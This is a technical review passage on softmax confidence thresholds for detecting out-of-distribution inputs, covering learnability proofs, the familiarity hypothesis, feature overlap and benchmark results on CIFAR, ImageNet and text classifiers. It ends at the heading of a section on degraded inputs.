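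If any pair of familiar and novel distributions is allowed, no method can reliably learn from familiar examples alone which inputs to accept, except in trivial cases, as Franc and colleagues proved. The difficulty arises when the same picture can occur in both distributions. It is better to accept that picture if novel inputs are rare and to reject it if they are common, but familiar examples don't show how common novel inputs are.

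Ruling out overlap does not guarantee learnability either. In an extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and colleagues (2024) examined filters that apply a softmax threshold to a fully connected ReLU network. Without overlap, a large enough network makes the task learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, but no network does if it is infinite. In the finite case, an algorithm could memorise every familiar input it sees and reject everything else.

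Digital images meet this condition in theory, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of CIFAR-10's size, far too many to memorise.

Fang and colleagues present their positive results as theoretical support for softmax thresholds, but that support is limited. The theorems show that some algorithm could find a suitable network for the filter, but they don't show that ordinary cross-entropy training would find it. They also allow the filter to use a different network from the one that classifies the input.

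Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition. Their algorithm may keep collecting familiar examples until it has enough, even if nobody can say in advance how many that will be. This turns several negative results into positive ones:

| Assumption about the data | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
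|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap of known width between familiar and novel inputs | yes | if the familiar inputs span a limited, known distance |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities has a known degree of smoothness | yes | if the familiar inputs span a limited, known distance |
| No overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region | no | no |
| The same, with a continuous familiar distribution | yes | no |

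The negative results for convex regions apply in two or more dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that if we assume only that there is no overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below p(1 − p), where p is the share of novel inputs. When p is 20%, this bound is 16%, little better than the 20% error from accepting everything. The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when the task is learnable.

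When a gap of known width separates familiar from novel inputs, a filter can succeed by accepting an input only if a training example lies within that distance. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. A softmax threshold on an ordinary ReLU network, by contrast, accepts inputs at unlimited distances in almost every direction. Proofs that some filters can succeed on well-separated data therefore don't establish that a softmax threshold will.

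Fang and colleagues leave the question open for novel inputs that resemble familiar ones. Their theorems also cover only new classes, so they don't show what a filter can do with degraded inputs whose labels are still correct.

### Identical scores from different inputs

Any filter that reduces an input to one number can completely miss a change in the data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper that extends a 2021 result by Zhang and others, proves this. If different inputs can get the same score, someone can change which inputs appear at each score without changing the share of inputs at that score. The filter's FAR then equals its TAR at every threshold. However, the altered distribution may just be a different selection of familiar inputs, such as pet photographs taken indoors, which an operator might not want to reject.

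A theorem in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) matters more for deployed systems because it covers any procedure that adjusts the threshold using unlabelled inputs. Suppose a threshold used to reject 5% of familiar inputs and now rejects 24% of all inputs. The known classes may have come to look different, with no new classes present. Or the familiar inputs may be unchanged, while 20% of all inputs now come from new classes and score below the threshold, since 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%. If the new-class scores have the same distribution as the familiar scores below the threshold, both cases produce the same overall distribution of scores.

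A procedure that uses only the scores must therefore treat the two cases alike. Lowering the threshold until only 5% of inputs fail is the right correction in the first case but accepts 79% of the new-class inputs in the second. Leaving the threshold unchanged catches all the new-class inputs in the second case but rejects 24% of usable inputs in the first. Someone has to look at some of the inputs to find out which case applies.

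## Experiments that trace the cause inside trained networks

Proofs that confidence can be high far from the training data don't show how often ordinary novel images get high confidence. The filter does much better than guessing at novelty detection, the task in most of the experiments below. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, put the filter's AUROC in published tests at roughly 75% to 99%, and found that methods designed for the task usually add only 1 to 5 points. They looked for an explanation in the final-layer features and then tried to measure how much each possible fault reduces the filter's performance.

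### Where a novel input has to land

In a network with only two classes, cat and dog, whose output weights are opposites, every input gets a logit of s for cat and −s for dog. The confidence is 0.50 at the decision boundary, where s = 0, and 0.95 at s = 1.5 or −1.5. If 95% of familiar inputs lie at least that far from the boundary, a threshold that accepts 95% of them rejects a novel input only when its s falls between −1.5 and 1.5.

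In the space of final-layer features, these values of s form a band along the boundary. Pearce and colleagues proved that the rejection region always has this shape when there are two classes with opposite weights. With more classes, a band separates each pair of neighbouring classes, and its edges curve where bands meet. To be rejected, a novel input therefore has to land nearer a decision boundary than nearly all the training data. Its distance from the training examples doesn't matter, so an input with s = 30 may lie far from the features of every cat in the training set and still have a confidence of practically 1.

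The directions of the weight vectors determine how much room lies between the classes. Pearce and colleagues proved, for bell-shaped clusters of features at equal distances from the origin, that cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and spread out evenly. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is then −1/(K − 1), so the vectors for three classes point 120 degrees apart. The weights of trained networks roughly matched this arrangement, although the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in more similar directions. An even spread also leaves novel inputs the most room to land near a boundary.

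To test whether the arrangement matters, they trained several versions of a small convolutional network on three classes of MNIST digits, using images of clothing from Fashion MNIST as the novel inputs. One version had ordinary trainable output weights, and the others had output weights frozen in different patterns. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the trainable version and the one with evenly spread weights reached a high AUROC. At least on a task this small, networks that are equally accurate on familiar images can differ greatly in how well they filter out novel ones.

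### Weak features and unusual combinations

Well-placed boundaries help only if novel inputs land near them. Leaving out the added constant, which is usually small, the logit of class i is

logitᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θᵢ

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the class's weight vector, ‖z‖ is the length of the input's feature vector and θᵢ is the angle between the two. Pearce and colleagues interpret ‖z‖ as the strength of the features and the largest cosine as the familiarity of their combination. A convolutional network responds most strongly to the patterns that helped it separate its training classes. A novel image usually lacks some of these patterns, which makes the feature vector shorter, or shows them in an odd combination, which turns the vector away from all the weight vectors.

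Suppose the pet classifier has three evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, and a typical cat gives a feature vector of length 4 that points exactly in the cat direction.

| Feature vector | Logits for cat, dog, rabbit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 |
| Half as long | 2, −1, −1 | 0.909 |
| Turned 40° towards dog | 3.06, 0.69, −3.76 | 0.914 |
| Half as long and turned 40° | 1.53, 0.35, −1.88 | 0.747 |

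Shortening the feature vector shrinks all the gaps between logits in proportion, so it lowers the confidence for any arrangement of weights. The effect of turning the vector depends on the arrangement. Pearce and colleagues proved that a lower top cosine means lower confidence when the weights are evenly spread and there are two, three or very many classes. With uneven weights, confidence can rise as the top cosine falls. In their counterexample, the weight vectors point left, right and up, and the feature vector starts out pointing right. Turning it slightly downwards reduces its top cosine from 1 to about 0.9 but raises the confidence from 0.665 to 0.700, mainly because the logit for "up" falls.

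Novel inputs thus tend to receive lower confidence, so the filter beats chance. But the drop can be too small to bring them below the threshold. In the table, a threshold of 0.90 rejects only the input that is both weak and unusual.

In experiments with ResNet18, a common 18-layer image classifier, Pearce and colleagues found that novel images tended to have shorter feature vectors and lower top cosines. Other findings on length conflict. According to *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), some researchers found shorter feature vectors for novel images and others found longer ones, and the lengths also vary between known classes.

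If a network filters for the features of its training classes, its most confident inputs should resemble those classes even when the inputs are random noise. Pearce and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white images, trained a network on them and then scored 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random patterns. The five most confident patterns for each digit were noisy but had recognisable traces of it. This supports their account that class features raise confidence, but it doesn't show that noise would fail a threshold, because the experiment looked only at the highest-scoring patterns.

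Depth seems to strengthen the effect. When Pearce and colleagues added convolutional layers to networks trained on MNIST or Fashion MNIST and used the other dataset as novel inputs, accuracy soon levelled off but AUROC kept improving. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports a related pattern within single networks, where layers near the end detect novel inputs best in most architectures. Combining a moderate number of layers usually works even better, so the last layers don't retain all the useful information.

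This filtering is also why Pearce and colleagues distrust intuitions drawn from low-dimensional examples. An input with only two values has no features to extract, and the obvious way to make an outlier is to scale up a familiar input, as in the theorem by Hein and colleagues.

### How much each cause of failure costs

Pearce and colleagues then divided the filter's failures among several causes. Saturation occurs when the computer rounds the confidence of both familiar and novel inputs to exactly 1, so confidence can no longer rank them. Extrapolation occurs when a novel input lands outside the training clusters but on the confident side of the band, like the input with s = 30. They count extrapolation together with ambiguity between known classes. If some familiar inputs are ambiguous and deserve low confidence, the threshold must be lower to accept 95% of familiar inputs, which narrows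 the band. Feature overlap occurs when a novel input and a familiar one get the same final-layer features, so no score computed from those features can separate them.

Pearce and colleagues compared AUROCs, starting with the entropy of the softmax probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which uses all the classes and ranked inputs slightly better than the top probability alone. To measure saturation, they divided the logits by 10 before the softmax and recorded the gain in AUROC. To measure extrapolation and ambiguity, they fitted a mixture of Gaussian clusters to the training features and scored each input by its density under that mixture. This score rejects inputs outside the clusters regardless of where the decision boundaries are, so they attributed its advantage over the softmax score to extrapolation and ambiguity. They attributed the remaining gap between the density score's AUROC and 100% to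 overlap.

They trained ResNet18 five times on each of five datasets and used the other four as novel data. The first three number columns give AUROC in percent, and the last two give losses in points.

| Training data | Softmax confidence | Entropy | Density model | Extrapolation and ambiguity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 87.4 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
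| SVHN | 90.7 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 87.7 | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Saturation lowered the score by 0.0 points on every dataset. The paper lists the CIFAR-10 overlap as 0.7, but it should be 10.7, which is the difference between 100% and the density score of 89.3% and the only value that gives the stated mean of 7.4. The paper's caption also describes saturation as the dominant cause, which contradicts the numbers and the main text.

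On average, overlap reduced detection performance more than extrapolation and ambiguity did, which Pearce and colleagues think contradicts common belief in the field. For the networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, however, the features separated familiar from novel images almost perfectly, and most of the loss arose in the step from features to confidence. For the other three, most of the loss was already present in the features. The figures explain the failures of entropy, but softmax confidence falls another 0.7 points short on average, and the method does not attribute this gap to any cause.

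In one case of overlap, a network whose training classes included ankle boots consistently represented MNIST digits with the features of a boot and classified them as boots with high confidence.

The zeros for saturation mean only that dividing the logits didn't improve the ranking, and confidence can still cluster near 1. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two CIFAR-100 images with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first correctly but ranked the true class of the second only 27th. Both images are familiar, so the example concerns error detection, not novelty detection, but a threshold of 0.99 would accept both.

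Networks pre-trained on ImageNet separated novel inputs from familiar ones almost perfectly. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned EfficientNetB1, another image classifier, separately on satellite photographs, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean plants, again treating the other four datasets as novel. Softmax confidence reached a mean AUROC of 99.0%. Saturation lowered AUROC by 0.3 points, extrapolation and ambiguity by 0.2, and overlap by 0.0. They attribute these small losses to the more varied features that a network learns from a large dataset. However, the architecture and all the datasets changed along with the pre-training, and a satellite photograph is probably easier to tell from a flower than a CIFAR-10 picture is from a CIFAR-100 one.

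### The familiarity hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis, which two researchers proposed in 2022, gives a similar account in terms of individual features. It holds that these detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all to the presence of new ones. The researchers formulated it for the highest logit, but argue that it also applies to softmax confidence.

The researchers first trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other four as novel. Images of the known classes activated about ten features above a level of 1, while novel images activated only about six. In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as dogs and trains, and treated seven others, such as cats and cars, as novel. To find the features that respond to the object and not its background, they blurred the object in each image of a known kind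 and recorded which features changed.

The researchers then took the novel image with the lowest top logit and compared it with the average for the class the network had assigned. Features that respond to the object and normally raise the logit accounted for 6.2 points of the shortfall, and all the other features that reacted to blurring accounted for about 1.3. Across 857 novel images, the same group of features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

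If the hypothesis is right and the score depends on familiar features, hiding those features should make a known object look novel. Blurring the objects in the familiar pictures reduced the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to guessing. Training on more classes should also improve detection, because the network learns more specific features. With ten known and ten novel CIFAR-100 classes, adding the remaining 80 classes to training raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. This tests the effect of richer training more cleanly than the EfficientNet comparison, because the architecture and the known and novel classes stayed the same.

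A novel input that contains familiar features should therefore pass. In a photograph of a fox next to a cat, the cat supplies all the features needed to raise the logit for "cat". The researchers inferred this about mixed scenes but did not test it. A novel input that resembles a known class can also pass. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes so similar to known ones that the network confuses them with high confidence.

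In *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026) trained a language model to mark biomarkers in clinical notes. The model correctly marked "ER" where it stood for estrogen receptor, but also marked it, with a probability of 0.999, in a sentence about a patient admitted to the emergency room. Jiwani and colleagues cite the causes listed by Pearce and colleagues but don't measure which one applies.

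*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) connects the hypothesis to feature overlap, arguing that detectors limited to familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of new features that the pre-trained network doesn't represent well. If no feature in the pet classifier responds to a fox's tail, the tail cannot change the feature vector, so a fox that otherwise looks like a cat gets the features of a cat.

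### Whether the features really overlap

Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the output weights, which turn features into logits. For any one class, many of these weights are close to zero because the features they multiply matter only to other classes. A novel image can therefore activate those features strongly without changing the class's logit much. In Hiera, a recent image transformer, they compared known images of one ImageNet class with the novel images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The mean top logits were close, at 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the novel ones, although the feature vectors looked clearly different. A score that also compares an image's features with the class average separated the two groups better, at 0.65 and 0.37.

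One experiment tested this idea by comparing each image with the class averages, using either the raw features or the features multiplied by the class weights. The score combined correct classification with the rejection of novel images. On NINCO, a set of images from new classes, ResNet-50 scored 0.681 with the raw features and 0.365 with the weighted ones, while Hiera, a newer network, scored 0.809 and 0.807. The weights therefore seem to discard a lot of information in ResNet-50 and very little in Hiera. Part of the ResNet-50 gap comes from wrong class predictions, however, because both versions also used similarity to choose the class.

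Deliberately constructed images can pass a softmax confidence threshold even when their features don't overlap with those of ordinary images. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 images altered so that people can no longer label them but the network still assigns them to their original class. Softmax confidence flagged none of them. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages, relative to the usual spread. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images, it flagged all the altered images beyond a modest level of alteration. Pearce and colleagues excluded such attacks from their study, so this result doesn't contradict their averages.

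Pearce and colleagues' division of blame depends heavily on the density model. If the model fits the training features badly, its errors count as overlap. They reduced this risk by tuning the model extensively, but they chose the settings that gave the best AUROC on the novelty tests, an advantage a deployed filter wouldn't have. The method can fail with a different density estimator. In the experiments on the familiarity hypothesis with six known CIFAR-10 classes, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 87.8% and the Mahalanobis distance only 59.7%. The same subtraction, starting from softmax confidence, would assign 40.3 points of blame to overlap and an impossible −28.1 to extrapolation and ambiguity.

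The results also depend on the choice of novel data. The Mahalanobis test used held-out classes from the same collection, while Pearce and colleagues used unrelated datasets. They warn that softmax confidence may be less effective on other kinds of novel input. Their novel data did not include degraded photographs of known classes.

A more direct test for overlap is to fit a score using examples of the novel data and measure how well it separates novel from familiar inputs. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, did this with final-layer features from 11 ImageNet networks and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100. They fitted a linear score to familiar images and half of a novel dataset, then tested it on other familiar images and the other half. The mean AUROC was 98.9% for ImageNet and 94.5% for CIFAR-100. Overlap can therefore account for at most 5.5 points on CIFAR-100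 in these tests. Pearce and colleagues attributed 17.5 points to it, but they used different networks and novel datasets.

When Lee and Kang fitted the score to some novel datasets and tested it on a different one, the AUROC fell to 91.7% for ImageNet and 74.7% for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, a distance-based score that used no novel data did better, at 80.8%. The features thus contain much of the information needed to separate inputs that appear to overlap, but a filter can't use it unless its developers already have examples of the novel inputs it will receive.

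## Benchmark tests with unfamiliar classes and datasets

When Lee and Kang tested a fitted score on a different novel dataset, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell by almost 20 points. Results for softmax confidence also depend heavily on which novel inputs the testers choose, so a benchmark figure means little without a description of the test data.

### The standard design and its first results

A tester trains a classifier on one dataset, then computes its softmax confidence on two groups of inputs. The first group comes from the same dataset but was not used in training. The second comes from another dataset, or from classes left out of training. Because the tester knows where every input came from, they can easily calculate how well confidence separates the groups.

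Hendrycks and Gimpel used this design in their 2016 tests. Some of their results are below, in percent.

| Training data | Novel data | AUROC | Mean confidence on novel data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (SUN) | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (SUN) | 91 | 56 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96 | 86 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Letters in computer typefaces (notMNIST) | 85 | 92 |
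| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75 | 65 |
| Newswire | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

The last two rows are for a program that labels each word as a noum, verb or other part of speech. Blogs contain the same parts of speech as newspapers, so these are shifted inputs, and a mean confidence of 93% may be largely justified. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the blogs as unusually close to the training data. The newsgroup test is a cleaner test of new classes, because none of the 15 labels is right for a post from the other five groups.

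The AUROCs may also be slightly too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the familiar group in one place as all the test images and in another as only those the network classified correctly. Their base rates fit the second description better, because familiar images make up 33% of the CIFAR-10 test against SUN but 27% of the CIFAR-100 test, where the network makes more errors. Leaving out the errors raises the AUROC, since wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence.

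The notMNIST result shows that AUROC can be respectable even when confidence on novel inputs is very high. A digit received higher confidence than a letter about 85% of the time, although confidence on the letters averaged 92%, presumably because most digits scored closer to 100%. Average confidence was higher on the letters than on the digits that the network misclassified, where it was 86%.

A filter with a fixed threshold would have done badly on these letters. At least 84% of them must have scored 0.50 or more, because if more than 16% had scored below 0.50, the mean would have been under 92% even if every other letter had scored 1. The operator would have needed a threshold very close to 1, and could have learned how close only by testing on actual digits.

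### How many novel images pass on ImageNet

Most of the 2016 tests used small images and few classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The novel inputs came from three datasets: ImageNet-OOD (classes from a larger version of ImageNet), Textures (close-ups of patterns) and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

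At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of the novel ones on average. Three other scores computed from the logits also accepted over 60% of novel images on average. The table gives the softmax false acceptance rate (FAR) at a 95% true acceptance rate (TAR) for three of the networks.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
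| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 55.1% | 62.7% |

A score that carried no information would accept 95% of the novel images at this setting. The softmax threshold accepts about two thirds of them, so it helps, but it is still a poor filter for an operator who needs to keep novel images out.

Li and colleagues found an even weaker result in text. They used BART, a language model, trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, softmax confidence had a FAR of 95.6%, no better than a random score. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, the FAR for the logit-based scores is above 92% in the main text, but the appendix table lists 82.6% for softmax confidence and at most 88.4% for the others.

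However, SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so its sentence pairs are shifted inputs that the model may well label correctly. A FAR of 95.6% shows that the filter cannot separate SNLI's captions from the mixed sources in Multi-NLI, but it does not measure how often the model labeled them incorrectly.

### Confidence as a preference between known classes

Li and colleagues argue that no small repair will solve this problem, because the training task does not require the network to learn what would make an input novel. In their example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns whatever features distinguish the two. If it is then shown an airplane that has one of the features that mark a dog, it may confidently label the airplane "dog", although the airplane looks nothing like either animal.

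Confidence measures how clearly the classifier prefers one known class to the others, while novelty detection requires an estimate of whether the input comes from the training distribution. Li and colleagues think that classifiers trained only on known classes are the wrong tool for this task, and call the approach "a wholly misspecified enterprise". They do not think the task is inherently hard, since a person can easily tell an airplane from a dog.

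A small network trained on the automobile and truck classes of CIFAR-10 labelled many images of dogs "truck". Its confidence on the dogs covered the same range as its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

In another experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to separate airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It then gave dogs almost the same final-layer features as cats, since nothing in its training had required it to tell them apart. A score based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. Because the features overlap so much, softmax confidence cannot do much better at separating the dogs from the cats.

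The same thing happens in networks trained on all of ImageNet. Every logit-based score performed at about chance level in distinguishing images in the "striped" category of Textures from familiar photographs. Many of the striped images lay far from the decision boundaries and had high confidence. ImageNet has a zebra class, so stripes may be one of the familiar features that raise a logit, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict. Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

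The filter can also reject familiar images, because the network gives some of them low confidence. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, although each has only one official label. If a photograph shows a desk and a lamp and their logits are equal, neither class can get a probability above 0.50, however clearly the network recognises both. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images, and confirmed that networks give them much lower confidence than other familiar images. The AUROC for separating these images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

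Classes that look alike have the same effect. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a network may spread its probability over several similar classes because the exact one is hard to determine, even when the object is familiar. If five dog breeds tie for the highest probability, the confidence is at most 0.20. Pearce and colleagues counted this ambiguity among their causes of failure because it forces the operator to lower the threshold.

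Li and colleagues argue that more training examples of cats and dogs only reduce uncertainty about which weights best separate the two classes. Unlimited examples would remove that uncertainty, but the network could still receive an image of an airplane, which belongs to neither class.

### How much of the error is unavoidable

Li and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the failure would remain with any score. Like Lee and Kang, they fitted a linear score to the final-layer features of familiar and novel images. They call it an oracle because a deployed filter would have no labelled novel images to learn from. They count the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% as irreducible error.

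On ImageNet-OOD, the irreducible error was more than 5 points even for the largest network, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on an internet-scale collection of images. The best of six existing scores, which included softmax confidence, always did worse than the oracle.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, since a linear classifier can only separate the features with a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some of the images that the oracle confused. The result also depends on the novel data. With other datasets, Lee and Kang's score left an average gap of only about 1 point on ImageNet networks.

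In most of these tests, the features contained information that the existing scores did not use. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for each novel dataset. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so here too an operator would need to know what kind of novel input to expect.

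The argument about cats and dogs shows that a classifier need not learn to recognise novelty, but not how often one will learn enough to do so by accident. A network that separates 1,000 classes needs many more features than one that separates two, and some of those features will also distinguish the known classes from new ones. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes usually helps, so the practical disagreement is about how much it helps.

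### Better classifiers and larger training sets

In *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022), Vaze, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman found that networks with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. If that holds generally, developers can improve the filter just by improving the classifier.

Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in 54 ImageNet networks of nine architectures. For networks of low and medium accuracy, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the relationship weakened. Networks with nearly equal accuracy could have quite different AUROCs, and the pre-training data mattered more.

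Some of the best results came from networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection of about 22,000 classes from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn. These networks had already learned from the supposedly novel classes before their final training on the 1,000 known ones. Their AUROC rose sharply, while their accuracy hardly changed. Li and colleagues treat this as a special case because a deployed system may encounter classes that were not in its pre-training data.

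Hendrycks and colleagues had raised the same objection to earlier reports that vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21K make novelty detection trivial. Those reports used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as each other's novel data, but more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10. To rule out such overlap, they collected photographs of over a thousand species missing from ImageNet-21K. They tested networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K and treated its classes as the familiar ones.

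The mean AUROC of softmax confidence was 54.6% for a ResNet, 53.7% for a vision transformer and 54.7% for an MLP-Mixer. For amphibians it was between 40% and 43%, so novel amphibians usually got higher confidence than familiar images. The transformer did no better than the other two models, so its architecture is unlikely to explain the earlier successes. These results are a less direct test of pre-training, because the classifier also had to choose among thousands of classes, many of them similar. Low confidence on familiar images could explain much of the poor result.

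The number of classes seems to matter in text as well. In *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) trained two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, to sort research paper abstracts into 132 subject categories, and held back another 44 as unknown. They counted a decision as correct if the system labeled a known abstract correctly or rejected an unknown one. With the threshold chosen on validation data that included unknown categories, softmax confidence scored 0.320 with both models. In a preliminary run with only eight categories, it scored 0.752 with BERT.

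With many categories, the softmax confidence method's score fell sharply once the threshold passed 0.2. A threshold of 0.90, which might suit a classifier with three classes, would have been useless in this test. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models were too weak for the task. They also note that abstracts in an unknown category, such as statistics, can closely resemble those in a known one, such as mathematics.

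Larger networks detect novel inputs better. In the tests by Li and colleagues, ResNet-18 accepted 71% of the texture images and ViT-G/14 DINOv2 accepted 48%. On ImageNet-OOD, the irreducible error also fell as networks grew, but extremely slowly, and a large gap remained between the oracle and the best score that doesn't use novel examples. These results support Vaze and colleagues' observation that accuracy and detection improve together, but not the conclusion that a good classifier is enough to detect novel inputs.

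### Near and far novelty

Researchers often divide novel inputs into near ones, which resemble the training data, and far ones, which resemble it less. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of objects and animals, other objects and animals are near, while digits, textures and scenes are far.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* that OpenOOD uses a different rule for ImageNet. Because ImageNet's classes are so varied that similarity is hard to judge, the benchmark divides novel datasets into near and far by how difficult they are to detect. Near novelty on ImageNet is therefore harder to detect by definition.

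The next table shows averages of the softmax results that Park and colleagues list for each novel dataset. Most of these results are a few years old and come from OpenOOD. The last two columns use the reversed version of FPR95.

| Training data | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Familiar images rejected, near | Familiar images rejected, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% | 48.2% | 31.7% |
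| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% | 54.8% | 58.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% | 90.1% | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 85.2% | 65.7% | 51.4% |

Park and colleagues do not state which class their FPR95 treats as positive. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does, for the same benchmark and networks, and its softmax figures for near novelty are within 0.02 points of theirs. The 65.7% here is therefore a share of familiar images rejected, whereas the 66.5% average in Li and colleagues' tests is a share of novel images accepted, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence.

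Far novelty is easier to detect in three of the four rows. It is slightly harder on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 76.1% for handwritten digits and 78.5% for the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. An input that looks completely different from the training images to a person may still lie on the confident side of a decision boundary.

Results for far novelty can also vary between training runs. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 five times with different random seeds. Softmax confidence had a mean AUROC of 86.1% against CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 88.2% against the house numbers in SVHN, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. In some runs the network gave highly confident labels to digits that resembled none of its classes, and a developer who trained only one network would not know whether it was one of these.

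### Contaminated test sets and the 2026 figures

Test sets for novelty often contain objects from the known classes. If a "novel" dataset of street scenes includes a photograph of a dog, a filter for a pet classifier should accept it, but the tester counts a false acceptance. Suppose a share q of the supposedly novel images is really familiar and passes at the same rate as other familiar images. The measured rate is then

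measured FAR = (1 − q) · true FAR + q · 95%

With a true FAR of 12% and one contaminated image in eight, the tester would measure about 22%.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports results for EVA02-L, a strong recent ImageNet network, using the best of 21 scores for each dataset. On 11 established novel datasets, the best FAR at 95% TAR ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% and averaged 22.6%. On pooled, cleaned samples of the same datasets, the best FAR was 12.2%. Part of the drop may come from the pooling, which weights the datasets differently from a simple average.

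Overlap between the test classes and the pre-training data lowers the measured FAR. EVA02-L, which was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, had a FAR of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, far below any result in Li and colleagues' softmax tests. ImageNet-21K contains the ImageNet-OOD classes. The 18.8% also came from the best of 21 scoring methods, which was not softmax confidence.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test set from labelling errors in ImageNet. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 validation images and assigned no valid class to 2,597 of them. Two annotators independently checked each of these, using image searches and comparisons with similar ImageNet classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, but was labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet.

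They ran the same 21 scores on eight networks. The lowest FAR from any score at 95% TAR was 80.2% on ResNet-50, 65.0% on EVA02-L and 64.4% on DINOv3-7B, the best of the eight networks. Softmax confidence is one of the 21 scores, so its FAR was at least this high on each network. These rates use the same definition as Li and colleagues' average of 66.5%.

The AUROC barely reflects the difference in difficulty between this test set and an easier one. EVA02-L's best AUROC was 84.2% on the new images and 83.3% on the hardest of the 11 older datasets, so an operator who compared only AUROCs would have judged the two about equally hard. The best FARs were 65.0% on the new images and 48.2% on the older dataset, though on each dataset the best AUROC and the best FAR came from different scores.

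With 655 images, the sampling error of each FAR is less than 2 percentage points. The choice of images matters more than this error. All of them had misled the people who labelled ImageNet, and more than half show a close relative of a known class, such as another breed or species. A typical stream of novel inputs would probably contain easier cases. However, the images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a filter could not use a difference in source to reject them, as it sometimes can when the novel images come from another dataset.

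## Degraded inputs: high acceptance with more errors

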